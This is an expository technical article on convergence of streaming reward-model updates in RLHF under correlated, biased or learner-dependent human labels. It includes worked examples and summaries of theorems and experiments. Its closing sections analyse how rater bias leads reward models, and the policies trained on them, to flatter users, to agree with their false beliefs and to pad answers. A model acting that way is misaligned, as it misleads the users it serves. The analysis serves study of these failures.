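# Convergence guarantees for online reward updates under non-independent human feedback

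## Streaming reward updates and what it means for them to converge

Online reward learning fits a reward function to human judgments, one judgment at a time. A reward function, or reward model, scores each output of an AI system, with higher scores for outputs that people like better. Developers train a system on a reward model when they cannot write down what they want as a formula. In the streaming version, the learner adjusts the reward model's parameters as soon as a new judgment arrives. A convergence guarantee is a theorem that states conditions under which the parameters settle and describes where they settle. The classical guarantees go back to 1951 and require the noise in each judgment to average to zero and be independent of the noise in earlier ones. Human raters often violate that requirement because they tire, share habits, and get used to the system they are judging.

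### From comparisons to a reward

Most of the judgments are comparisons. A rater compares two responses to the same prompt, and the label y is 1 if the rater prefers the first and 0 if the second. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and the contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers asked for comparisons because in some tasks people found them easier to give than numerical scores.

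Turning such labels into scores requires an assumption about how scores produce choices, usually the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the chance that a rater prefers the first response is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, in which the reward stands for whatever aspects of a response the rater uses.

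Much of the theory also assumes that the reward is linear, meaning it equals φ·θ, where φ is a fixed feature vector for the prompt and response and θ is the parameter vector to learn. The Bradley–Terry probability then becomes σ(z·θ), where the feature difference z is the first response's features minus the second's. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, suggest taking φ from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, so that θ replaces that layer's weights.

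The reward model is one component of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model by reinforcement learning to score well on that reward. They most commonly train the reward model in a single pass through the stored comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had instead run all the processes at once, in a loop. The policy (the rule by which the system chooses its outputs) produced behaviour, people compared samples of it, the reward model trained on all comparisons so far, and the policy kept training against the changing reward. Collecting feedback during training improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses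 in the reward model. It also meant the policy determined which samples the raters saw.

### One label, one step

The standard loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that came in. Li and colleagues write out its gradient, (σ(z·θ) − y)z. A step of size a_t against that gradient gives the basic reward update:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + a_t (y_t − σ(z_t·θ_t)) z_t

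The bracket is the label minus the prediction. Suppose the two features are accuracy and length, and the current parameters are θ = (0.8, −0.1). The first response exceeds the second by one unit of accuracy and two of length, so z = (1, 2). Then z·θ = 0.6, and the model predicts that the rater will pick the first response with probability 0.646. The rater picks the second, so y = 0 and the bracket is −0.646. With a step size of 0.1, the parameters move by −0.0646 × (1, 2), to about (0.735, −0.229). The prediction for the same pair is now 0.569. If the rater had picked the first response, the prediction would have risen only to 0.685, because the label would have been closer to the original prediction.

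The Elo rating system used in chess is a special case of this rule. Each player has one parameter, and z has +1 in the first player's place and −1 in the opponent's, so the winner's rating rises by exactly as much as the loser's falls. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry likelihood with a fixed step size. Theorems about Elo therefore apply to the reward update with this choice of features.

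### The mean field and the two step-size conditions

The mathematics for rules of this kind is called stochastic approximation. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, Robbins and Monro (1951) looked for the point where an unknown increasing function takes a given value, when each experiment returns only a noisy reading of the function. One of their applications already used yes-or-no labels to find the dose to which half of all subjects respond. The n-th subject receives a dose x_n, and y_n is 1 for a response and 0 for none. The next dose is x_n + a_n(½ − y_n), which is a little lower after a response and a little higher otherwise. Robbins and Monro proved that under their conditions the expected squared distance from the right dose goes to zero. They also assumed that each reading depends on the past only through the current dose, which is the original form of the fresh-noise requirement.

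For the reward update, the counterpart of the unknown function is the mean field, the average direction of the update at a fixed θ:

h(θ) = E[(y − σ(z·θ)) z]

Here E averages over the comparisons and the raters' answers. The zeros of h are the possible limits. In the simplest case, raters compare one pair of responses repeatedly, with z = 1, and 70% of answers favour the first. Then h(θ) = 0.7 − σ(θ), which is positive below θ = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847 and negative above, so on average the update moves θ towards 0.847 from either side.

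Each update equals a_t times the mean field plus a_t times an error, the amount by which this particular label departed from the average. Without the errors, the updates would be Euler's method, which solves a differential equation in small steps, applied to dθ/ds = h(θ). The time s is the sum of the step sizes so far. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) traces to Ljung the proof strategy of showing that the errors average out and then inferring the long-run behavior of the updates from the differential equation.

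Two conditions on the step sizes, usually named after Robbins and Monro, make this work.

- The sum of the a_t diverges. The bracket in the update is always smaller than 1 in size, so no step is longer than a_t times the length of z. If the step sizes had a finite sum, the learner could travel only a finite distance. With a_t = 1/t² the sum is about 1.645, and in the one-pair example a learner that starts at θ = −3 can never reach 0.847, however many labels arrive.
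- The sum of the a_t² is finite. When the errors are fresh their variances add, each weighted by a_t², so a finite sum means that the noise still to come shrinks to nothing. A constant step of 0.1 fails this condition, and the parameters go on jittering for ever.

The choice a_t = 1/t satisfies both conditions. Vidyasagar (2022), in *Convergence of Stochastic Approximation via Martingale and Converse Lyapunov Methods*, shows that for a mean field with a single, suitably attracting zero, the finite sum of squares keeps the parameters bounded, and the diverging sum then brings them to the zero. The theorem does not require fully independent noise. It requires only martingale-difference noise, meaning that the error averages to zero given everything that happened before.

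### Three ways in which human labels fail to be independent

"Non-independent feedback" covers three different troubles, and each spoils a different part of the argument.

Labels are correlated when they share a slowly changing cause. A wine judge, for example, may be generous on some evenings and harsh on others. We therefore learn less from twenty scores given on one evening than from twenty given on separate evenings, even if the judge is fair in the long run. A rater who grows careless towards the end of a shift produces correlated labels in the same way. The long-run mean field can still be correct, but the next error is partly predictable from the last few. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) identifies this as the difficulty. The classical proof relies on the martingale differences that independent noise gives, and noise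 with memory generally doesn't give them, so the proof no longer applies as it stands.

Bias means that the average label is wrong, so averaging more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. If raters favour the longer response whatever it contains, the zero of the mean field moves even when their labels are independent and the step-size conditions hold.

Dependence on the learner means that labels depend on the current model. For example, a chatbot's users may come to prefer the style they have learned to expect from it. In this case h(θ) is an average over labels that are partly a result of θ, and any limit is a stable point, meaning a value that is optimal for the data it produces. Letting the current model choose which pair to show next is a milder form of dependence, because the answer can still carry fresh noise once the pair is fixed.

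The general scheme in *Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited* (2026) can represent two of the three problems. Besides martingale-difference noise, it includes Markov noise, a hidden state with memory whose transition probabilities may depend on the current parameters. The hidden state can represent a rater's fatigue, and the dependence of its transitions on the parameters can represent the rater's reaction to the model. Bias has no separate term in the scheme. It is part of the mean field, so a convergence proof need not address it. A real rater can show all three problems at once, for example by clicking on the left-hand response when tired and getting tired sooner as the model's answers grow longer.

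### What "converges" can mean

Authors use the word for at least five different results.

- Almost surely to a point. With probability one, θ_t approaches a single value θ⋆. This is Vidyasagar's conclusion, and the classical form of the guarantee. It gives no speed.
- In mean square at a rate. The expected squared distance from θ⋆ after t labels stays below an explicit bound. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, derive a bound of order 1/t for step sizes proportional to 1/t, provided that the constant of proportionality is large enough. If it is too small, the rate can be arbitrarily bad.
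- To a neighbourhood. With a constant step size, Chen and Maguluri show that the influence of the starting point dies out geometrically, while an error proportional to the step size remains. For Elo, Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, prove that the ratings settle into a fixed probability distribution. What converges is the distribution, and the ratings themselves keep moving. The average rating under it typically differs from the player's true skill, and the expected distance from true skill is at most of order √K for small K, where K is Elo's step size.
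- To a stationary point. If the reward model is a neural network, the loss can have many valleys, and proofs usually show only that the gradient goes to zero in an averaged sense. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proves such a result for its own reward update, calls it the strongest guarantee available without assuming convexity. The point reached may be a poor one.
- Low regret. Regret is the total prediction loss along the way minus the loss of the best fixed θ chosen in hindsight. If it grows more slowly than the number of labels, the learner predicts almost as well per label as that best θ, although its parameters need never settle.

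Regret bounds require the fewest assumptions about the raters. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) point out in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that Elo is an instance of online gradient descent, whose regret bound holds for any sequence of labels, even one picked by an adversary. Their statistical tests rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight datasets, including people's votes between 129 language models in Chatbot Arena. Yet on six of the eight, Elo or a close variant predicted the next outcome better than rating systems that do not assume a single scale of strength. On the Arena votes, Elo's average loss was 0.661, compared with 0.662 for a system that tracks a separate win rate for every pair of models and 0.693 for always predicting 50%. This is good evidence that the update can be useful when its model is wrong. It is weaker evidence about the reward itself, because low regret only means that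 the average loss is close to that of the best Bradley–Terry fit in hindsight, and that fit may still misdescribe what people want.

An update can converge to the wrong limit, and proving that it converges is usually easier than proving that the limit is right. In the earlier pair, attentive raters prefer the first response 70% of the time. If raters answer one comparison in ten by coin flip, as Christiano and colleagues assumed when fitting their reward model, that response wins 68% of the time. With fresh noise and steps of 1/t, the basic update then converges almost surely to 0.754, whereas the attentive judgments correspond to 0.847. Christiano and colleagues included the coin flips in their prediction formula, which corrects the error if the true rate is about one in ten.

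Some published bounds separate the two claims. The bound in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has a term of order 1/√T for T training steps, another of order √(log M / M) for M human evaluators per query, and a third from cutting off long trajectories. More training steps shrink the first term but not the second. Other papers claim more convergence than their mathematics supports. *NPO* (2025) updates an alignment score from a stream of user reactions, coded 0, 0.5 or 1, and cites Robbins and Monro for convergence but leaves explicit proofs of the rate to future work. Each update moves the score by a fixed fraction η of the gap between reaction and score. A fixed step size violates the Robbins-Monro condition that the squared step sizes have a finite sum, so with noisy reactions the score can at best keep fluctuating within a neighbourhood.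 Whether that neighbourhood contains the right value depends on the paper's assumption that reactions are noisy readings of one stable preference.

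## The guarantee when each label carries fresh noise

When raters answer according to the Bradley–Terry model and each answer carries fresh noise, reward updates approach the true parameters θ⋆ at a known rate. This holds even if the learner chooses each comparison based on all earlier answers, as long as its choices keep covering the features that matter.

### Queries may depend on the past

The assumption is that, given the history and the current pair, the rater prefers the first response with probability σ(z_t·θ⋆). This restricts only the label, so the query may depend on the history in any way. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) states the condition in nearly this form and adds that the comparison model must stay the same over time.

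To see why this is enough, let u = z_t·θ_t be the predicted reward difference, u⋆ = z_t·θ⋆ the true one, and D_t the squared distance from θ_t to θ⋆. Expanding the square after one basic update gives

D_{t+1} = D_t + 2a_t (y_t − σ(u))(u − u⋆) + a_t² (y_t − σ(u))² ‖z_t‖²

Averaging over the label, with the past and the query held fixed, replaces y_t with σ(u⋆), so the middle term becomes −2a_t (σ(u) − σ(u⋆))(u − u⋆). Because σ is increasing, the two factors in parentheses have the same sign, so this term is never positive, whichever pair the learner picked. The last term is at most a_t²‖z_t‖², and the second step-size condition makes its sum over t finite. Apart from a finite total amount of noise, then, each query on average either brings the parameters closer to θ⋆ or leaves their distance from it unchanged.

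The label errors y_t − σ(u⋆) are therefore martingale differences, so their running sum is a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value.

Adaptive queries distort simple averages. Suppose a rater is indifferent between two responses, and the learner asks about them once and repeats the question only if the first answer was 1. The average answer is 0 half of the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 0.375, although the true probability is 0.5. The sum of the errors (each answer minus 0.5) is −0.5, 0 or +1 with the same probabilities, so its expected value is zero. The convergence proof relies only on this sum, but confidence intervals require further analysis.

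### One step per label, with a matrix for a step size

The obvious way to use all the labels is to refit after each one, choosing the θ that makes all the answers so far most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate). Refitting at label t takes time of order t log t and requires storing all t comparisons. The basic update avoids both problems, but it uses the same step size for well-measured and unmeasured features. In *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues remove this weakness with one-pass reward modelling.

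Their learner keeps a matrix that records how much the past labels have revealed in each direction:

C_t = λI + Σ_{i<t} σ′(z_i·θ_{i+1}) z_i z_iᵀ

Here σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is the slope of the logistic function, and λI is a starting value that keeps the matrix invertible. Each term is the curvature of one past label's loss, taken at the parameters the learner held just after that label. The next parameters are the θ, among those no longer than a fixed bound B, that minimises

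g_t·θ + (1/2η)(θ − θ_t)ᵀ C̃_t (θ − θ_t)

where g_t = (σ(z_t·θ_t) − y_t)z_t is the gradient for the new label, η is a constant, and C̃_t is C_t plus η times the new label's own curvature. The first term pulls θ towards the new label. The second penalises movement, most heavily in directions that past labels have already pinned down. Methods of this form go by the name of online mirror descent, and the matrix defines what Li and colleagues call the local norm. The minimum has a closed form:

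θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η C̃_t⁻¹ (y_t − σ(z_t·θ_t)) z_t

If the result is longer than B, the learner projects it back. This update is the basic one with a matrix in place of a_t. In a direction that the queries repeatedly cover, C_t grows in proportion to t and the step shrinks like 1/t, so each direction has its own Robbins–Monro schedule.

In the earlier example, the parameters were (0.8, −0.1) for accuracy and length, the comparison was z = (1, 2), and the rater picked the second response. Suppose past labels have produced a curvature of 20 for accuracy and 2 for length, and let η = 1. The new update lowers the accuracy weight by 0.022 and the length weight by 0.440, whereas the basic update, with a step size of 0.1, lowered them by 0.065 and 0.129. The new method applies most of the correction to the length weight because past labels gave less information about it.

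Storage is constant in the number of labels, but the matrix still has d² entries for d features, or nearly 17 million for the 4,096 features of Llama-3-8B. Li and colleagues therefore never form the matrix in their experiments. They approximate the step with three rounds of conjugate gradient, an iterative method for solving linear equations, and replace the accumulated curvature with the current loss's curvature plus a growing damping term. Their theorems cover only the exact update.

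The central theorem gives a region around θ_t that contains θ⋆ at all times at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

√((θ⋆ − θ_t)ᵀ C_t (θ⋆ − θ_t)) ≤ β_t, with β_t of order √d (log(t/δ))²

The error in a direction with curvature c is therefore at most β_t/√c. If c grows in proportion to t, the error falls as 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors.

The constants are much less favourable than the rate. The theorem sets λ = 84√2 η(dL² + BL³), where L bounds the length of the feature vectors φ, and η = ½ log 2 + BL + 1. With B = L = 1 and 4,096 features, λ is about 1.14 million. Each label adds at most L² = 1 to the curvature in any direction, so it would take more than a million labels about the same feature for the data to outweigh the starting value. The experiments used at most 30,000 labels and a damping of 0.8. The theorem shows how the error scales, but developers can't use it to work out how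 many labels they need.

### The non-linearity coefficient κ

A label carries little information when its answer is nearly certain. The curvature it adds is proportional to σ′(u), which is 0.25 at a reward difference of zero and close to nothing at a difference of 10. The non-linearity coefficient κ is the largest value that 1/σ′(u) can take over all allowed comparisons and parameters. Some algebra gives

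1/σ′(u) = 2 + e^u + e^(−u)

Rewards lie between −BL and BL, so no difference exceeds 2BL, and κ ≤ 2 + exp(2BL) + exp(−2BL).

With BL = 1, rewards run from −1 to 1, the favourite in the most lopsided comparison has an 88% chance of winning, and the bound is 2 + 7.389 + 0.135 ≈ 9.5. With BL = 5, that chance rises to 99.995% and the bound to about 22,028. Making the reward range five times as wide therefore raises the bound on κ about 2,300-fold. Li and colleagues measured κ during training at 171.62 ± 85.49. The mean corresponds to a reward difference of about 5.1, which gives the favourite a 99.4% chance of winning. A label on such a pair adds about 1/43 as much curvature as a label on an evenly matched pair.

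They compare their bounds with the published ones for refitting in three settings. In the passive setting, the learner takes whatever comparisons arrive. In the active setting, it always queries the pair about which C_t leaves the most uncertainty. In deployment, users supply the prompts and see both responses, so the learner shows the response with the highest estimated reward and a second one that combines high reward with distance from the first. The table leaves out logarithms, and v is a coverage factor that depends on which comparisons the data contain.

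| Setting | What is bounded | One-pass update | Refitting, earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Reward lost by the final policy | v√(κd) | vκ√d |
| Active | Reward lost by the final policy | d√(κ/T) | d√(κ/T) |
| Deployment | Total reward lost over T rounds | d√(κT) | dκ√T |

In the first and last rows, the one-pass update's bound is smaller by a factor of √κ, which is about 13 at the measured κ. But both columns hold upper bounds, so this doesn't prove that refitting learns more slowly. The computational gain is more certain, since the one-pass update takes the same time for the millionth label as for the first.

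κ still appears under the root in every row, and it grows exponentially with the reward range. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* finds this exponential growth in all earlier algorithms for online RLHF and gives one, SE-POPO, whose label requirement grows only polynomially with the range. The improvement matters most for questions with objectively correct answers, where preferences are very lopsided. It comes from a different exploration method, so a learner that runs the updates above doesn't inherit it.

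### The Llama-3 experiments

Li and colleagues tested the method on reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback-binarized, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4, rather than human annotators, scored four responses to each prompt, and the dataset pairs the highest-scoring response with a random one of the other three.

In the passive test, both methods trained on 30,000 random comparisons. The one-pass update reached a lower loss sooner than maximum likelihood trained by stochastic gradient descent, and was more accurate on held-out comparisons. The gap narrowed when both methods used the Adam optimiser. Li and colleagues suspect this is because Adam already uses some curvature information.

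In the active test, each method could use only 6,400 comparisons, chosen either at random or for their information value. The test was also run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Llama-3 accuracy (%) | Llama-3 time (s) | Qwen2.5 accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5 time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random | 69.51 ± 0.5 | 4,876 | 67.36 ± 0.5 | 4,653 |
| Maximum likelihood, active | 69.82 ± 0.4 | 4,982 | 67.25 ± 0.4 | 4,701 |
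| One-pass, random | 68.97 ± 0.6 | 1,456 | 66.80 ± 0.5 | 1,312 |
| One-pass, active | 70.43 ± 0.3 | 1,489 | 67.11 ± 0.5 | 1,325 |

The one-pass update was more than three times as fast throughout. Its accuracy advantage is doubtful, and the results show nothing close to a thirteenfold statistical gain. With active selection, it led by 0.6 points on Llama-3 and trailed slightly on Qwen2.5. With random selection, it trailed by about half a point on both.

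For deployment, they fed the data in 20 successive chunks, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write responses and a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model to judge them. Their rule for choosing the two responses earned more cumulative reward than picking at random, picking the best two, or picking the best and the worst. In all three tests the labels came from a stored dataset or a fixed model, neither of which changes through fatigue or in response to the learner. The experiments are good evidence that one pass can replace refitting and take a fraction of the time, but they don't test what happens when the fresh-noise assumption fails.

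### Directions that no query covers

Every basic update is a multiple of z_t, so if all the comparisons are between responses of equal length, the length weight keeps its initial value however many labels arrive. In the one-pass method, the curvature in the length direction stays at λ, so the region that contains θ⋆ never narrows in that direction.

Features that always occur together cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Suppose every comparison has z = (1, 2) or a multiple of it, so that the more accurate response is always the longer one. The labels then determine only the sum θ₁ + 2θ₂. The parameters (0.8, −0.1) and (0, 0.3) both give a sum of 0.6, so they fit any amount of such data equally well. For a response that is more accurate but shorter, with z = (1, −1), the first set predicts that raters prefer it 71% of the time and the second predicts 43%, so a policy trained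 on the second would learn to pad its answers.

The coverage factor v in the passive bound measures this risk. It is small when the data contain many comparisons in the directions that the best policy's responses occupy, and large otherwise. Active selection removes the factor because the learner keeps seeking the least explored direction according to C_t. Li and colleagues cite a result by Das and colleagues that if prompts are instead sampled uniformly, the reward gap may fail to shrink as labels accumulate.

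A pair of responses adds almost no curvature when one is very likely to be preferred, even if the two are far apart in feature space. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, therefore recommend pairs that explore the feature space and have moderate reward differences. They score candidates by their Fisher information, which for a linear last layer is the same σ′(z·θ) z zᵀ that the one-pass method adds up. Asghari, Chute and colleagues update the reward model and the language model incrementally as choices arrive, and select queries using a network that represents uncertainty about the reward. With Gemma models, they matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Their system also adds a small positive nudge to each training signal, so the improvement can't be attributed to exploration alone.

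*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the parameter error for rewards that are not linear in θ by linearising the model around the learned parameters. The paper's offline algorithm keeps the parameters within the space that the preference data define, so that the policy can't exploit directions the data don't constrain.

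### Confidence intervals for the reward

A developer needs to know the estimate's distribution, not just its convergence rate, to judge whether the reward difference between two particular responses is real or due to sampling error. Adaptive queries and unequal raters each make that distribution harder to derive.

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, use adaptive queries to rank several language models, each with its own parameter vector. The learner chooses which two models to compare on each new prompt. At first it picks a random pair with probability t^(−α), where α lies between 0 and ½, and otherwise compares the apparent best model with a random opponent. After a preset time it stops exploring. Up to logarithmic factors, the error bound falls like t^(α−1/2) in the first stage and like 1/√t in the second. The curvature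 matrix is the difficult part of the proof because it is built from comparisons that past labels helped to select. They control it with martingale inequalities for matrices, then apply a correction to the estimate and prove that the result is asymptotically normal.

In simulations with 500 repetitions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time once enough data had accumulated. The theorem requires coverage assumptions, including that each model is the best choice for a reasonable share of prompts. In the same simulations, a learner that never explored estimated the parameters poorly.

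*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models raters who differ in reliability. It multiplies the reward difference by a rationality factor that depends on the rater's characteristics, such as age or expertise. With a reward difference of 0.6, a rater with factor 2 picks the better response 77% of the time, and a rater with factor 0.5 picks it only 57% of the time. A rater with a negative factor tends to pick the worse response. The learner estimates the reward and the rationality function together, in alternating gradient steps. Having to estimate the raters' reliability generally increases the variance of the reward estimate, so an interval that left out this increase would be too narrow.

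Over 2,000 simulated datasets, the 95% intervals covered the true parameters 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons. Their average length fell from 2.547 to 1.636 and then to 1.263. The true parameters were all between ¼ and ½, so even the shortest intervals were usually too wide to determine a parameter's sign, and useful precision would take many more labels.

Neither procedure is streaming. Lu and colleagues refit to the whole history at each step, while Liu and colleagues make repeated passes over a fixed set of independent samples and need a starting point near the truth. The one-pass region from Li and colleagues holds for a streaming learner with adaptive queries, but its constants are the very large ones given above. It also assumes that all raters share one Bradley–Terry model.

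### The line that needs fresh labels

The one-pass proof has to show that θ⋆ fits the labels nearly as well as the learner's parameters. But θ_{i+1} has an advantage in fitting y_i because it was updated using that label. Li and colleagues therefore introduce an intermediate forecast q_i, which averages the predictions of many parameter values scattered around θ_i and is fixed before y_i arrives. The geometry of the update bounds the gap between q_i and θ_{i+1} for any labels, but bounding the gap between θ⋆ and q_i requires a probabilistic argument.

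Let p_i(y) = P(y | z_i, θ⋆) be the Bradley–Terry probability of answer y, and q_i(y) the forecast's. The amount by which θ⋆ has done worse than the forecasts is the logarithm of the product of the ratios q_i(y_i)/p_i(y_i). The shortest way to bound that product is to average one ratio over the next label, given the past:

p_i(1) · q_i(1)/p_i(1) + p_i(0) · q_i(0)/p_i(0) = q_i(1) + q_i(0) = 1

The product is therefore a martingale that starts at 1, and the chance that it ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. Dependent labels break this argument, because the cancellation works only if the rater's actual probability, given everything so far, is the p_i in the denominator.

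A rater might prefer the first response 90% of the time in one mood and 50% in another, with each mood lasting for many labels and a long-run average of 70%, as θ⋆ predicts. If the learner's parameters have followed the recent answers, its forecast is 0.9 in the first mood and 0.5 in the second. The expected ratio in the first mood is 0.9 × 0.9/0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1/0.3 ≈ 1.19, and it is also about 1.19 in the second. The expected product therefore grows by about 19% with each label instead of staying at 1, and the bound on the distance to θ⋆ no longer follows.

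## Biased labels: which reward the updates settle on

Biased raters move the limit away from the true parameters θ⋆ by a distance that depends on the size of the bias and on how strongly the mean field pulls the parameters towards its zero.

### How far a bias can move the limit

Let h be the mean field that unbiased raters would produce, so that h(θ⋆) = 0. Suppose it is strongly monotone with constant μ > 0, meaning that for any two parameter values

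(h(θ) − h(θ′))·(θ − θ′) ≤ −μ‖θ − θ′‖²

The pull towards the zero then grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. Biased raters add a shift B(θ), whose length is at most b, so the new limit θ_b satisfies h(θ_b) + B(θ_b) = 0. Putting θ_b and θ⋆ into the inequality gives

μ‖θ_b − θ⋆‖² ≤ −h(θ_b)·(θ_b − θ⋆) = B(θ_b)·(θ_b − θ⋆) ≤ b‖θ_b − θ⋆‖

Dividing by μ‖θ_b − θ⋆‖ yields the displacement bound:

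‖θ_b − θ⋆‖ ≤ b/μ

Paul, Shenoy and Mahindrakar (2026) prove in *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations* that the updates end up near θ⋆ even when the bias never fades. They assume martingale-difference noise, the two Robbins–Monro step-size conditions and parameters that stay bounded. Their main theorem gives no formula for the distance, but their calculation for the strongly monotone case does. With its free constant set to 1/μ, half the squared distance to θ⋆ changes at a rate of at most −(μ/2)‖θ − θ⋆‖² + b²/(2μ). This bound is negative whenever the distance exceeds b/μ, the same radius as above.

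*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) distinguishes a constant offset from a bias that shrinks as the parameters approach the solution. If this bias is at most c‖θ − θ⋆‖ with c < μ, the inequality above implies that θ⋆ is the only possible limit. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* that bias can also build up as the learner changes.

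For the reward update, b is at most the average of the change in the label probability times the length of z. The constant μ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of E[z zᵀ] divided by the non-linearity coefficient κ. A given bias therefore shifts the learned reward more when answers are nearly certain. If raters favour the first response of an evenly matched pair 53% of the time instead of 50%, the learned reward gap moves from 0 to 0.12. If the same three-percentage-point bias lowers a 99.4% preference to 96.4%, the gap falls by 1.8.

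Poor coverage has a similar effect. Suppose the responses in each pair differ in length by only 0.1 units, and raters pick the longer one 53% of the time when the two are otherwise equal. That preference is about 0.12 in log-odds, so the learner fits a length weight of 1.2 per unit. A policy that later writes responses five units longer gets 6 extra units of reward, even though raters never compared responses that differed so much in length.

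Neural reward models are not strongly monotone, so the bound doesn't cover them. *Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search* (2017) proves a weaker result for losses with many local minima. It shows that the parameters converge to a neighborhood of the set of minima, and it bounds the radius of that neighborhood.

### Random flips shrink the gaps

Suppose raters press the wrong button on one comparison in ten. When the true reward gap is 1, attentive raters would pick the better response 73.1% of the time. With the errors, the recorded share of choices for the better response is 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 68.5%. The basic update converges to the gap that matches this share, ln(0.685/0.315) ≈ 0.78. The displacement is therefore 0.22, below the bound of 0.235 for b = 0.046 and μ = 0.197.

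Flipping labels at a rate ρ below one half preserves, on average, the order of the two responses in a pair. If p is the true preference, the recorded preference is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p, which exceeds 50% exactly when p does. But flips shrink the learned reward gaps, and larger gaps shrink more. At a flip rate of 0.1, a true gap of 3 becomes 1.83, and no learned gap for a single pair can exceed ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

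This uneven shrinkage can reverse the order of responses that raters never compare directly. Suppose A is truly better than C by 3, B is better than D by 1.4, and D is better than C by 1.4, so A is better than B by 0.2. If raters see only those three pairs, the learner puts A above C by 1.83 and B above C by 2 × 1.055 = 2.11, so it ranks B above A. Comparing A with B directly would move the learned gap between them back towards the correct sign.

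A known flip rate ρ can be included in the prediction, which becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)σ(u), just as Christiano and colleagues' formula accounts for coin-flip answers. The labels also contain evidence of the rate, because agreement never exceeds 90%, even on the most lopsided pairs.

### A bonus for flattery reverses the order

Suppose raters add 0.5 to the reward of any response that flatters the user, and one flattering response is truly 0.3 worse than its rival. The raters behave as if the gap were −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, so they pick the flattering response 55% of the time, compared with 43% for unbiased raters. The learned reward gap converges to +0.2.

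A learner that follows the majority is more likely to get this pair wrong as it collects more labels. It is wrong 63% of the time with 11 labels, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001. Testing the reward on new labels from the same raters doesn't reveal the error, because the biased reward predicts those labels better than the true reward does. On this pair, the biased reward has an expected loss of 0.688 per label. The true reward has 0.719, which is worse than the 0.693 for always predicting 50%.

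The flattery labels also fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with a reward that includes the bonus, so a goodness-of-fit test can't detect the bias. Such a test can in principle detect the ceiling that random flips create.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and pair each response that agrees with the belief with each response that corrects it. They then average, over all these pairs, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and data are unlimited, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this average log-odds is positive.

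The average log-odds can be negative even when the agreeing response wins most comparisons, because a few agreeing responses that raters strongly reject can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth. It wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 ≈ −0.09, so the reward favours correction.

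When the Bradley–Terry model holds only approximately, the average reward gap is at least the average log-odds minus e/(m(1 − m)). Here e is the average error of the fitted probabilities, and m is the smallest distance of any true or fitted probability from 0 or 1. With e = 0.02 and m = 0.1, this last term is about 0.22, so if the average log-odds are 0.5 in favour of agreement, the average reward gap still favours agreement by at least about 0.28.

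### Evidence of bias in human labels

Public reward models sometimes favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues added such a belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of N responses produced more agreement as N grew, and on the others it produced less. This is good evidence that a biased reward changes behaviour, but weaker evidence that raters are biased, because a reward model may also favour a false answer when it fails to detect the error.

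Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may share the misconception. They did not test this, but a streaming learner that uses reactions from ordinary users relies on people judging responses to their own prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In the company's early assessment, the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

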